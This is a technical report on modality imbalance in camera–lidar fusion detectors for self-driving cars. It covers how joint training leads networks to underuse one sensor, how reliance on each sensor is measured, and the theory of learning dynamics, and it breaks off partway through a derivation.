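# Modality imbalance and over-reliance on one sensor in learned fusion networks

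## Camera–lidar fusion and the problem of uneven use

Modality imbalance is a defect in which a neural network with more than one kind of input, or *modality*, comes to rely mostly on one and makes poor use of another that contains information that would improve its answers. Camera images, laser-scanner points, sound and text are all modalities. The defect occurs in networks that answer questions about pictures, recognise hand gestures or classify video. It also occurs in self-driving cars, where perception networks usually combine cameras with lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser light.

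### What a camera and a lidar record

A camera records light that is already in the scene. Each pixel stores a colour and a brightness, and an image has enough pixels to show lettering, brake lights and the outline of a pedestrian in fine detail. But pixels don't record distance, and a small car nearby can fill the same area of the image as a large one further away. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) classes the camera as a passive sensor, which depends on ambient light, and lidar as an active one, which sends out energy and measures what comes back.

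A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. If the round trip takes time $t$, the target lies at distance $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. The echo from a car 40 metres ahead arrives after about 267 nanoseconds. Pulses in many directions produce a *point cloud*, a list of positions in space, each with a value for how strongly the surface reflected the pulse. The positions are precise, but there are few of them and they have no colour.

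Cameras sample a scene far more densely than lidar does. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains a thousand 20-second driving scenes, recorded with six 1600-by-900-pixel cameras and a spinning 32-beam lidar accurate to about 2 centimetres. The lidar's beams fan out over 40 degrees, so at 40 metres neighbouring beams are roughly 90 centimetres apart and only one or two hit the back of an ordinary car. The same car covers roughly 2,000 pixels in the front camera's image. Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl point out in *Multimodal Virtual Point 3D Detection* (2021) that the lidar may return only one or two points in total for a small or distant object that covers hundreds of pixels in the camera image.

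### One car on its way through a fusion detector

A 3D object detector turns this data into a list of boxes, each with a class, position, size and heading. *UBD-Bench* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides the typical camera–lidar detector into four parts: a camera pathway, a lidar pathway, a module that fuses the two, and a decoder that produces the output. Each pathway, which processes one modality before fusion, is called a *branch*, and a detector's decoder is usually called the *detection head*. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely copied detector with these four parts.

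The camera branch shrinks each image to 256 by 704 pixels, and an image network turns it into a grid of 32 by 88 cells. Each cell holds a *feature vector*, a list of numbers that summarises its patch of the picture. The car now covers about three cells by two. The grid doesn't give the car's distance, so the network computes probabilities for 118 distances for every cell, from 1 to 60 metres in half-metre steps. It then places a copy of the feature vector at each of those distances along the line of sight, scaled by the probability. If nearly all the probability is at 40 metres, the car's features land in the right place, but if it is spread from 35 to 45 metres, the features cover ten metres of road. With six cameras, this produces about two million points per frame.

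The network then places these points on a *bird's-eye-view* (BEV) grid, an overhead map of the ground around the vehicle, divided into squares that are, for example, 40 centimetres wide. It adds up the features in each square and discards the points' heights.

The lidar branch reaches the same grid more easily because its points, including the few on the car, are in the right place from the start. It sorts the points into small boxes (*voxels*) 7.5 centimetres wide, runs a three-dimensional network over the voxels and flattens the result along the vertical axis.

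Both maps now cover the same ground, and the fusion layer joins the two feature vectors in each square end to end. A few further layers mix neighbouring squares, which helps where the camera features were placed slightly off. The detection head then computes a heatmap for each object class. The car should appear as a peak in the "car" heatmap, about a hundred squares ahead of the vehicle, and other outputs give the car's size, heading and velocity. The finished box does not show whether the evidence for it came from both sensors or from lidar alone.

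This layout is still in use. The detector in *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (2026) has two branches, a shared grid, and a head that predicts centres. The image network accounts for 17.5 million of its 118.7 million parameters. Other detectors use a set of *object queries* instead of a shared grid. Each query is a vector that stands for one possible object and gathers features from both sensors.

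### Joint training

Training sets the parameters of such a network, which are its millions of adjustable numbers. The network processes an example, and a *loss function* measures how far the output is from the correct answer. The *gradient* measures how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. *Gradient descent* moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

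In *joint training* this happens to all the branches and the fusion layers together, on the error of the combined output. Earlier fusion methods often froze the image network and trained only the rest; Liu and colleagues trained BEVFusion from end to end. A toy version with one number per sensor makes the consequence visible. Let the output be $\hat y = w_C x_C + w_L x_L$, with $x_C$ from the camera and $x_L$ from the lidar, and let the loss be $\tfrac12 (y-\hat y)^2$, where $y$ is the correct answer. With step size $\eta$, gradient descent changes the two weights by

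$$\Delta w_C = \eta\,(y-\hat y)\,x_C, \qquad \Delta w_L = \eta\,(y-\hat y)\,x_L .$$

The factor $(y-\hat y)$, the error of the whole network, is the same in both equations, and neither has a term that measures the camera's contribution separately. In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024) derive the corresponding equations for networks with many layers. In these networks too, the correlation between a branch's input and the shared output error drives that branch's learning.

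### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Fusion networks differ in the layer at which they combine the modalities. For a network with $L$ layers that combines them at layer $L_f$, Zhang and colleagues call the fusion *early* when $L_f = 1$, *late* when $L_f = L$, and *intermediate* otherwise. BEVFusion is an intermediate design, and Gammelli and colleagues call fusion on a BEV grid the workhorse of the field. An early design combines nearly raw data, for instance by giving each lidar point the colour of the pixel it falls on.

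"Late fusion" can mean two different things. In the driving survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a late-fusion system runs images and lidar through entirely separate detectors and merges their results. Engineers can train those detectors independently, with no shared error. A late-fusion network in Zhang and colleagues' sense keeps its branches separate until the last layer but still trains as one system.

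### The detection score and the attack

Most results for driving networks are reported as *mean average precision*, or mAP. A detector gives each box a confidence score and keeps only the boxes above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises *recall*, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and usually lowers *precision*, the share of its boxes that are correct. Average precision is essentially the area under the curve of precision against recall. Caesar and colleagues count a box as correct if its centre is within a set distance, measured along the ground, of the centre of a real object of the same class. They compute average precision for each of ten classes at four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres), and mAP is the mean of the forty values. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) reports an mAP of 72.5, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a recent camera–lidar detector on the nuScenes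 test set.

Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance over the more common box overlap partly to accommodate cameras. A camera-only detector may recognise a pedestrian correctly but place the box a metre too far away, where it no longer overlaps the real one. Under their rule, such a box still counts at the wider distance limits. However, the benchmark leaves out objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). A detector therefore gets no credit for finding an object that only its cameras picked up, so mAP can understate what a camera adds.

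An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to a network's input that someone has chosen in order to make the output wrong. Fog and electronic noise also spoil inputs, but nobody aims them at the network. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$, no larger than some limit $\varepsilon$, that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

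A common way to attack a fusion network is to use gradients to increase the loss instead of reducing it. The attacker holds the parameters fixed, computes how the loss depends on each pixel or lidar point, and changes the input in the direction that raises the loss. This may mean slightly altering pixel values, putting a printed pattern on an object, or adding, removing or shifting lidar points. If the attacker can reach only one of the two sensors, the attack's success depends a good deal on how much weight the network gives to the other.

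### Two sensors ought to be safer than one

Using both sensors is partly a safety measure, because cameras and lidar fail under different conditions. Caesar and colleagues cite the view that a mix of sensors gives redundancy against sabotage, breakdown, bad weather and blind spots.

Classical sensor fusion has a precise version of this expectation, which Gammelli and colleagues work through. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity with independent Gaussian errors of variance $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The best estimate weights each reading by its precision, which is one divided by the variance, and the precisions simply add up:

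$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ of the combined estimate is therefore smaller than either of the two. A second sensor always helps, however poor it is.

The camera may add little to the lidar's estimate of a car's position. If, for illustration, the lidar's error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the camera's 2 metres, weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance gives the camera a weight of about 0.25 per cent. The camera would get most of the weight for telling a police car from a taxi. Uneven use is therefore not a fault in itself, and a network that takes its distances almost entirely from lidar may be doing the right thing. But inverse-variance weighting assumes that someone knows how noisy each sensor is and sets the weights to match, whereas in a jointly trained network the weights come from gradient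 descent.

### Networks that use mainly one input

The problem became widely known through visual question answering, a task in which a network receives a picture and a written question about it. Many networks answered from the question and ignored the picture. *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) cites reports from 2016 onwards that networks exploited statistical regularities between the wording of questions and answers. If nearly every training question about the colour of a banana has the answer "yellow", a network can do well on these questions without the image, but it will answer wrongly when the banana is green. Researchers responded in part with more balanced datasets, in which the answer is harder to guess from the question alone, and Zhang and colleagues credit these with reducing the bias.

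The same behaviour appears in tasks that have no questions, so a flaw in the questions cannot fully explain it. Wu and colleagues trained a network to recognise hand gestures from colour and depth video, with a branch for each. Each branch had its own output, and links passed information between the branches. When they removed the depth information from the colour branch's output, that output lost 63 per cent of its accuracy. Removing colour information from the depth branch's output reduced its accuracy by 1 per cent. They concluded that the network relied on depth and made almost no use of colour. They also cite a network for recognising human actions from images and sound that performed worse than one trained on images alone. In driving networks, the camera branch is usually the weak one.

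Research groups have tended to give the problem their own names. Zhang and colleagues list *unimodal bias* (Cadene and colleagues, 2019), *greedy learning* (Wu and colleagues, 2022), *modality competition* (Huang and colleagues, 2022), *modality laziness* (Du and colleagues, 2023) and *modality underutilization* (Makino and colleagues, 2023). The terms differ slightly in meaning. Wu and colleagues call a training process greedy when it produces models that rely on only one of the available modalities, so their term covers both the training and the resulting model. Zhang and colleagues define unimodal bias more narrowly, as learning from different modalities at different times during joint training, so a network with this bias could still end up using both.

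Recent papers use these terms inconsistently. *Modality Equilibrium Matters* (2025) uses both "modality laziness" and "modality bias" for over-reliance on the dominant modality, which it links to greater vulnerability to adversarial attacks. *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) uses "competition" to mean that strong modalities, once they have converged, suppress weak ones, and "imbalance" for the subject as a whole. *Rebalanced Multimodal Learning with Data-aware Unimodal Sampling* (2025) treats modality imbalance as the reason joint networks sometimes perform worse than single-modality ones.

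In this report, *modality imbalance* means that a trained network uses one modality much less than it could, while another modality dominates. In a vehicle, these are the *underused sensor* and the *dominant sensor*. The definition applies to the finished network, whatever caused the imbalance. It compares what the network takes from a sensor with what it could have taken, and an ordinary mAP score shows neither.

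## How reliance on a sensor is measured, and when it counts as imbalance

Three quantities help determine whether a detector that depends mostly on lidar is underusing its cameras. *Information* is what a sensor's data could contribute to the answer, whatever network processes it. *Reliance* is how much the output of a particular trained network depends on that sensor. The *shortfall* is the performance a network loses because it learned to use the sensor poorly. Unequal reliance counts as imbalance only if there is a shortfall. Most published measures capture only reliance.

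### A worked example

Suppose two sensors measure the same distance, with independent errors of variance 1 and 9. Weighting each by its precision gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the combined estimate has a variance of

$$0.9^2 \cdot 1 + 0.1^2 \cdot 9 = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9 .$$

The variance rises tenfold, to 9, if the first sensor fails and the estimator falls back on the second, but only to 1 if the second sensor fails. The estimator therefore relies much more on the first sensor, but this is not a fault. No other pair of weights that add up to one gives a smaller variance, so the shortfall is zero.

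Other weights raise the variance above 0.9. Ignoring the second sensor raises it only slightly, to 1. Equal weights raise it to 2.5, so a perfectly balanced estimator does worse than the first sensor alone. Swapping the weights, to 0.1 for the first sensor and 0.9 for the second, raises it to 7.3.

The best weights also depend on the conditions. If fog raised the first sensor's variance to 100, the best weights would be about 0.08 and 0.92, giving a variance of 8.3. Keeping the old weights would give a variance of 81. A network can therefore have no shortfall in clear weather and a large one when its lidar degrades, so a claim of imbalance is incomplete without the conditions it applies to.

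### How much information each sensor carries

The usual way to estimate how much information each modality carries is to train a separate network on each one and compare the scores. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the nuScenes validation scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 real objects. Both detectors found 37.8 per cent of the objects, only the lidar detector found 22.4 per cent, only the camera detector found 8.6 per cent, and both missed the rest. The lidar detector therefore found 60.2 per cent in total, and keeping every object found by either detector would have raised this to 68.8 per cent.

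The share of objects that only the camera detector found varied a good deal by type, at 16.8 per cent for traffic cones and 2.9 per cent for trucks. The camera detector was also the better of the two for cones overall. Its exclusive detections were most common at 10 to 30 metres, where a small object returns few lidar points but still covers enough pixels to be detected. These shares depend on the chosen detectors, and a weaker camera network would have made the camera itself look less informative. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, note that single-modality accuracy, a common indicator of imbalance, is sensitive to input noise.

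Single-modality scores also cannot show how the information overlaps. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, use a decomposition that splits the information two inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about an answer $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S .$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either input provides. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information unique to each input, and $S$ is synergy, the information available only from the two combined. If the two inputs are identical, all the information is redundant. If the answer is 1 exactly when two binary inputs differ, all the information is synergy, because the inputs determine the answer together but neither is useful alone.

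Some recent work reports how informative each modality is separately from how much the model relies on it. *VT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for networks that combine images with tables, uses one ratio to compare how informative the two modalities are, based on the errors of single-modality models. A second ratio compares how much the combined model depends on each. Heavier reliance on one modality is much less concerning if that modality is also more informative.

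### Why equal reliance is the wrong target

Two audio-visual datasets show the difference between a justified preference for one sensor and a harmful one. CREMA-D contains clips of actors expressing six emotions, and AVE contains ten-second videos of 28 kinds of event. *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (Wei, Luo and Luo, 2025) trained networks on sound alone, on images alone and on both.

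| Accuracy, per cent | CREMA-D | AVE |
|---|---|---|
| Sound alone | 57.3 | 62.2 |
| Images alone | 62.2 | 31.4 |
| Joint training | 58.8 | 66.2 |

On CREMA-D, the joint network did worse than a network using images alone. Its sound branch outperformed its image branch, although images were the more informative source. On AVE, sound was far more informative, and a joint network that favoured it beat both single-modality networks. Three methods that adjust gradients to even out the branches improved accuracy on CREMA-D but lowered it on AVE, to between 63.6 and 65.6 per cent.

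The paper derives the best weights by minimising the variance of a weighted sum of the two branches' outputs. This gives the inverse-variance rule of the worked example, in which equal weights are best only when the variances are equal. The derivation omits correlation between the branches' errors, which would change the best weights. A network trained with a method based on the rule reached 72.9 per cent accuracy on AVE and depended about three times as much on sound as on images. Joint training had therefore fallen short of the achievable accuracy even where it favoured the right modality. Part of the gain probably comes from extra losses that train each branch separately, so the result does not isolate the effect of the weighting rule.

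*PDMP* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by most of the same group, distinguishes the modality that performs best alone from the one that dominates joint training. It compares the branches by the ratio of the total size of the class scores each contributes, where 1 means equal contributions. On CREMA-D, accuracy was highest at a ratio of 0.71, with the image branch contributing more. On AVE, moving the ratio to 1 reduced accuracy.

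The two papers agree that equality is the wrong target, but they differ on how to treat sound in CREMA-D. In 2025 the group raised accuracy by multiplying the sound branch's gradient by five, and in 2026 it recommended slowing that branch down. It is also unsettled which modality is better on that dataset. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *BalanceBenchmark*, obtained 59.4 per cent from sound alone and 58.1 from video alone, the reverse of the earlier order. A single-modality score depends on the network and training recipe as well as the sensor, so a small difference between two such scores is weak evidence about which sensor should get more weight.

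### Removing or blanking a sensor

The most direct test of reliance replaces one sensor's input with zeros, or with an empty point cloud, and records the loss of accuracy:

$$\Delta_m = A(f) - A(f_{-m}) .$$

Here $A(f)$ is the accuracy of the network with all its inputs and $A(f_{-m})$ is its accuracy with modality $m$ blanked. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) instead adds up the absolute changes in the network's output scores when $m$ is blanked. This needs no labels, but the scores can change a lot without changing the prediction.

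Blanking also gives the network an input unlike anything in its training data. In the worked example, if the true distance is 20 metres and the second sensor reads zero, an estimator that keeps its weights of 0.9 and 0.1 will report 18 metres on average. Its mean squared error rises from 0.9 to 4.8, whereas an estimator that ignored the blanked sensor would have an error of 1. Most of the second sensor's apparent importance therefore comes from treating a blank as a measurement. A camera–lidar network trained without examples of six black camera images may fail in the same way.

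Retraining the network without the sensor avoids the unfamiliar input, but it doesn't measure how much the original network relied on that sensor. The new network may learn to extract more from the remaining sensor, so the comparison shows how much performance is lost even after retraining.

### Why two redundant sensors can both look unimportant

Suppose a network classifies 95 per cent of objects correctly with both sensors, with the camera alone or with lidar alone, but only 10 per cent with neither, when it can only guess. Removing either sensor while keeping the other does not lower its accuracy, so a removal test gives both sensors a score of zero, even though the network needs at least one of them to do better than guessing.

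A second network uses only lidar and has learned nothing from the camera. Removing the camera again causes no drop in accuracy, but removing lidar causes a drop of 85 points. The camera has the same score in both networks, even though it is a working backup in the first and unused in the second. Both networks are equally accurate on clean data, so only a test with lidar missing reveals the second network's shortfall.

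*Multimodal Fusion Balancing Through Game-Theoretic Regularization* (Kontras, Strypsteen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same ambiguity using conditional mutual information, which measures what one modality adds once the other is known. When a network has learned from a dominant modality, this value can be close to zero for the other. A low value may mean that the second branch learned little, or that it learned the same things as the first.

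### Shuffling one modality

Shuffling replaces one sensor's input with real data from a different example, so each input still looks normal but one is wrong for the scene. For example, the network might receive camera images of one street and a lidar scan of another.

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned this into a standard measure. After training, they swap one modality at random among the test examples, five times per example, and compute

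$$P(m) = \frac{A(f) - A(f_{\text{shuffled } m})}{Z} .$$

$Z$ can be the network's own accuracy, which makes different networks on the same task comparable. It can also be the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, which helps in comparing tasks. If shuffling the images lowers accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent, the first choice gives a score of 0.25. If always guessing the most common answer scores 50 per cent, the second gives 0.4. A negative score means the network does better with the wrong images than with the right ones.

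Gat and colleagues applied the score to networks that answer questions about pictures. The newer, more accurate networks tended to use the pictures less than their predecessors did, which accuracy alone would not have shown. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (2025) uses the same method to describe datasets, partly because the method is simple with two modalities.

Shuffling a sensor's input gives the network misleading evidence rather than simply removing evidence. If distances in the worked example vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 10 metres, shuffling the second sensor raises the error variance from 0.9 to 2.9, whereas ignoring that sensor would raise it only to 1. The score also depends on how different the swapped examples are. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) shows that swaps within a class and swaps between classes have opposing effects that can cancel in the average, and recommends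 scoring the two separately. *MSCR* (2026) notes that shuffling can break useful interactions between modalities, and treats the resulting change in the prediction only as a proxy for reliance.

Redundancy remains a problem because shuffling one modality may have little effect if the network can answer correctly from either and tends to follow whichever gives the more confident prediction. Gat and colleagues note that the score will be close to zero on an easy task where any modality is enough.

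### The conditional utilization rate

The gesture figures in the previous section come from a measure that Wu and colleagues call the *conditional utilization rate*. Let $A(f_1)$ be the accuracy of branch 1's output when it receives information from both modalities. Let $A(f_1')$ be its accuracy when information from modality 0 is cut off. The rate for modality 0, given modality 1, is

$$u(m_0 \mid m_1) = \frac{A(f_1) - A(f_1')}{A(f_1)} .$$

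Wu and colleagues cut off the information from the other branch by replacing its signal on each link between the branches with that signal's average over the training set. The receiving branch then gets the same signal for every example, so the signal carries no information about the current one. An average disrupts the network less than zeros would, although it may be a value that no real input produces.

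In this notation, the gesture results are $u(\text{depth} \mid \text{RGB}) = 0.63$ and $u(\text{RGB} \mid \text{depth}) = 0.01$, where RGB is colour video. Wu and colleagues measure imbalance as the difference between the two rates, which is 0.62 here and can range from −1 to 1.

Their control experiment shows why that difference cannot establish a shortfall. They trained networks on two copies of the same input, and many still relied heavily on one copy. The favored copy varied from run to run, and the differences averaged out to about zero. With two distinct modalities, the preference was systematic, averaging about 0.4 on the gesture data. A large difference in a single network may thus reflect only its random starting point, and when the inputs are identical, the network loses no information by favoring one.

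The joint gesture networks averaged 79.8 per cent accuracy, against 77.6 for the best single-modality network. Joint training therefore helped, but the utilization rates do not show how much more it could have helped. Wu and colleagues measured a shortfall directly in an experiment with coloured digits. In the training data, the colour of one image was almost enough to identify the digit, but in the test data it was not. The joint network reached 45 per cent accuracy on the test data, while a network trained only on the other, grey image reached 99.

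### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperate. Each player receives the average of what they add, taken over every order in which the players could join. In a fusion network the players are the modalities and the payoff is usually accuracy. Writing $V(1,2)$ for the accuracy with both modalities, $V(1)$ and $V(2)$ for the accuracy with one, and $V(\varnothing)$ for the accuracy with neither, the first modality's share is

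$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[V(1,2) - V(2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[V(1) - V(\varnothing)\big] .$$

The first bracket is the ordinary removal test, and the second is what the modality achieves alone. Including both solves the problem of redundant sensors. In the example with 95 per cent accuracy, the first bracket is zero and the second is 85 points, so each sensor gets 42.5 points. In the example with two noisy sensors, using precision as the payoff gives them shares of 90 and 10 per cent, the same as their weights.

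Hu and colleagues add a *cooperation score*, which separates redundancy from synergy:

$$C = V(1,2) - V(1) - V(2) + V(\varnothing) .$$

It is −85 points for the redundant pair. It is +50 points for two binary inputs that give the answer only in combination, because one input alone is no more accurate than guessing.

The Shapley calculation still requires running the network without a modality, so it has the same problem with blank inputs. Hu and colleagues found the problem worst when both modalities are missing, because a network's output for all-zero input is arbitrary, so they use the most common class as the prediction in that case. Kontras and colleagues warn that Shapley estimates can also be unreliable for high-dimensional inputs.

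The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) applies two measures to ten models that take text, video and sound. Corrupting the sound lowered accuracy by 1 per cent or less, which suggests that sound hardly matters. But the Shapley value of sound was negative in seven of the ten models, meaning that adding sound made their answers worse on average across the possible combinations of inputs. Text was the dominant modality on both measures.

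Xu and colleagues turned Shapley values into an imbalance score, $|\phi_1 - \phi_2|$, to compare 17 rebalancing methods. With two modalities the score reduces to $|V(1) - V(2)|$, the difference between the network's accuracy with only the first input and its accuracy with only the second. It does not depend on the joint accuracy or measure what either modality could have contributed. On CREMA-D, accuracy rose at first as the score fell, then stopped improving, and at the lowest imbalance it could drop below that of the untreated network. They attribute this to the different amounts of information in the modalities, and recommend "relative" over absolute balance.

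### Gradient sensitivity

A network's gradients show how strongly its output reacts to a very small change in each input. One simple measure averages the size of the gradient over many examples:

$$G_m = \mathbb{E}\,\left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_m} \right\| .$$

In the worked example these values are the weights, 0.9 and 0.1, but they depend on the units. If the second sensor reported centimetres instead of metres, its value would be 0.001, although the estimator would behave as before. There is no natural conversion between a grey level in a pixel and a centimetre in a lidar point, so comparing the two requires choosing a scale.

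Gradients also measure only the effect of small changes in the input. When a classifier assigns nearly all the probability to one class, such changes barely affect its output, so the gradient of its output probability can be close to zero even for the sensor the prediction depends on. Amit and colleagues report that *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, is unstable and depends on the choice of blank. They raise a similar objection to attention weights, the numbers some networks use to select features, because these weights can be altered without changing the predictions.

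Sensitivity is more useful for studying attacks, which work through small changes. Gong and colleagues consider how fast a perturbation can change a branch's *margin*, its score for the correct class minus that for the highest-scoring other class. Multiplying this rate by the modality's weight gives a *vulnerability indicator*. Neither the rate nor the indicator shows whether the branch learned as much as it could have.

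### The branch probe

A test for a shortfall needs a reference for what the sensor could have contributed. In UBD-Bench, Liu and colleagues use the same branch trained alone. Their test, the *paired frozen-branch probe*, has five steps:

1. Train one network on a single sensor and another on both sensors.
2. Take the branch for that sensor from each network, from the raw input up to a chosen layer, and freeze its parameters.
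3. Attach a new output module to each branch. The two modules have the same design and the same initial parameters.
4. Train only these modules, with the same data, settings and number of training steps.
5. Score both on the same validation set.

If $P$ is the score, the result for sensor $v$ is

$$\Delta_v = P(\text{branch } v \text{ from the joint network}) - P(\text{branch } v \text{ trained alone}) .$$

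A negative value means that the jointly trained branch is a worse basis for the task than the one it is compared with. The two sides differ only in the frozen branch, and the test needs no blank or mismatched inputs. The camera branch had a negative value in every driving network that Liu and colleagues tested.

The probe measures the quality of a branch, so it would not detect a fusion layer that gives a good branch almost no weight. A lower score also does not always mean that the whole network performs worse. A camera branch trained alongside lidar might learn less about distance, which lidar estimates better, and more about recognising objects. It would then do badly on its own without harming the combined output. To confirm a shortfall, one has to improve the branch and check whether the full network improves too.

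Another kind of probe takes less compute and can run during training. In *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026) attach a small linear classifier to each branch and block its gradients, so that training the classifier does not change the branch. They call the difference in accuracy between the best and worst classifiers the *utilization gap*. Because the gap compares modalities with each other rather than with what each achieves alone, a large gap can mean either that a modality was poorly learned or that it carries little information. The gap is high on CREMA-D, where rebalancing helps a great deal, but also on two sentiment datasets where text alone is almost enough and earlier rebalancing methods brought only modest gains.

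A joint network can also be compared with an *ensemble*, which combines the predictions of separately trained single-modality networks. Kontras and colleagues found that most earlier rebalancing methods failed to outperform the ensemble. A joint network that scores below its ensemble is definitely underperforming, but one that scores above it may be too, because the ensemble cannot learn interactions between the modalities.

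| Measure | Question it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate single-modality networks | How much information does each sensor carry? | Depends on the network and training recipe; misses synergy |
| Removing or blanking | How much does accuracy depend on the sensor being present? | Unfamiliar input; redundant sensors both score near zero |
| Shuffling (perceptual score) | How much does accuracy depend on the sensor matching the scene? | Adds misleading evidence; hides redundancy |
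| Conditional utilization rate | How much does one branch's output need the other modality? | Needs an output for each branch; can be lopsided without any loss |
| Shapley value | What is the sensor's average contribution, alone and in combination? | Still requires blank inputs; equal shares need not be best |
| Gradient sensitivity | How strongly does the output react to a tiny change in the input? | Depends on units; local |
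| Branch probe | Did joint training leave the branch worse than training it alone? | Does not show whether the network uses the branch |

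## Why joint training learns one sensor before the other

In joint training, every branch learns from the error that the whole network still makes. A branch that learns quickly reduces this error, which may remove the signal a slower branch could have learned from.

Early in training, a camera–lidar detector misses most cars, so the loss is high and both branches get large gradients. If the lidar branch soon learns to recognize the shape of a nearby car, the fused output finds most nearby cars with little error. The camera branch may still confuse cars with hedges, but gradient descent changes its parameters in proportion to the error of the fused output, which is now small for nearby cars even if the camera features are poor. From then on, the camera branch learns mostly from the objects that lidar gets wrong.

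### The error that the branches share

In the earlier example with one weight per sensor, both updates contained the same output error. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) proves that this error is also the only link between the branches in networks that concatenate two feature vectors and apply a linear output layer. If one branch performs much better than the other, it largely determines the error signal that both receive.

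*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) analyses a network that combines text and images, in which text has the higher signal-to-noise ratio. The text branch therefore soon removes most of the error. Because the image encoder's gradient is proportional to the same error, it shrinks towards zero even if the image features are still poor.

But a smaller error shrinks both gradients by the same factor, so it cannot by itself explain why one branch gets ahead. That depends on the other factors in each gradient, such as how much weight the fusion layer gives each branch. *RollingQ* (2025) tracked the gradients of the sound and image encoders in networks that fuse the two with attention. The sound encoder's gradient rose in mid-training, as attention began to concentrate on sound. Both gradients later fell with the loss, but the image encoder's never overtook the sound encoder's, so the image encoder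 had no late period of catching up.

The training error can even run out before any branch, including the strongest modality's, has learned much. In an experiment in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), three modalities had access to 1, 1 and 99 per cent of the data. A separate network for the third modality reached 74.4 per cent accuracy, but the encoder for that modality inside a late-fusion network reached only 2.6 per cent. The paper attributes this to the fused network having already fitted its training examples, which left no error to learn from.

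A branch can learn from an error only if the error varies with that branch's input, so a small error that is related to the input can be more useful for training than a large, unrelated one. A theory of joint training therefore has to include this relationship as well as the size of the error.

### Why late fusion learns in two steps

Zhang and colleagues developed such a theory for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Such a network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, but it learns differently from a single layer because each layer's gradient contains the other layers' weights as factors. The theory assumes two modalities, $x_A$ and $x_B$, with zero mean, a single number $y$ as the target, a squared-error loss, small random starting weights and a small learning rate.

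The smallest example has two layers and one weight per layer in each branch. With late fusion, the output is

$$\hat y = a_2 a_1 x_A + b_2 b_1 x_B .$$

Let $e_B$ be the average over the training data of $(y-\hat y)\,x_B$, which measures how far the remaining error still varies with $x_B$. Gradient descent changes branch B's weights by

$$\Delta b_1 = \eta\, b_2\, e_B, \qquad \Delta b_2 = \eta\, b_1\, e_B .$$

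If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both zero, neither can change, however large $e_B$ is. If they are tiny but nonzero, they grow slowly at first. The network can therefore fit $y$ as well as it can from $x_A$ while branch B has barely changed.

Such a state lies near a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. Late fusion has two sets of these points, one where the network uses only A and one where it uses only B. Training passes close to one of them on its way to the solution that uses both, so the loss falls, levels off and falls again. During the flat stretch, called the *unimodal phase*, the network has learned one modality but not yet the other.

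With early fusion, the two inputs share the second weight:

$$\hat y = c\,(a x_A + b x_B), \qquad \Delta b = \eta\, c\, e_B .$$

As the network learns A, the weight $c$ grows, which also speeds up the learning of $b$. If $c$ is nonzero, $b$ is zero and the error is still correlated with $x_B$, then $b$ starts to change immediately, so this state is not a stationary point. Early-fusion linear networks therefore have no saddles at which they use only one modality, and they learn both almost simultaneously.

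### How long the second modality takes

While the weights are small, a branch grows exponentially, at a rate set by how strongly its input correlates with the target. The theory uses these averages over the training data:

- $S_{yA}$ and $S_{yB}$, the averages of $y\,x_A$ and $y\,x_B$, which relate each input to the target;
- $S_A$, the average of $x_A^2$, and $S_{AB}$, the average of $x_A x_B$, which relates the inputs to each other.

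If the inputs are vectors, these quantities are vectors and matrices, and bars such as $|S_{yA}|$ denote length. They are correlations in a loose sense, since they depend on the units of the data and can exceed 1. The modality with the larger value of $|S_{yA}|$ or $|S_{yB}|$ comes first, and it is labelled A by convention. If the weights start at size $u_0$, the network learns A at about

$$t_A = \frac{1}{\eta\,|S_{yA}|}\,\ln\frac{1}{u_0} .$$

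Branch B grows too, but more slowly. Once the network has fitted A, branch B has only the part of its correlation with the target that A cannot account for, which is $S_{yB} - S_{yA}S_A^{-1}S_{AB}$. Adding the time before and after that moment gives the ratio of the two learning times:

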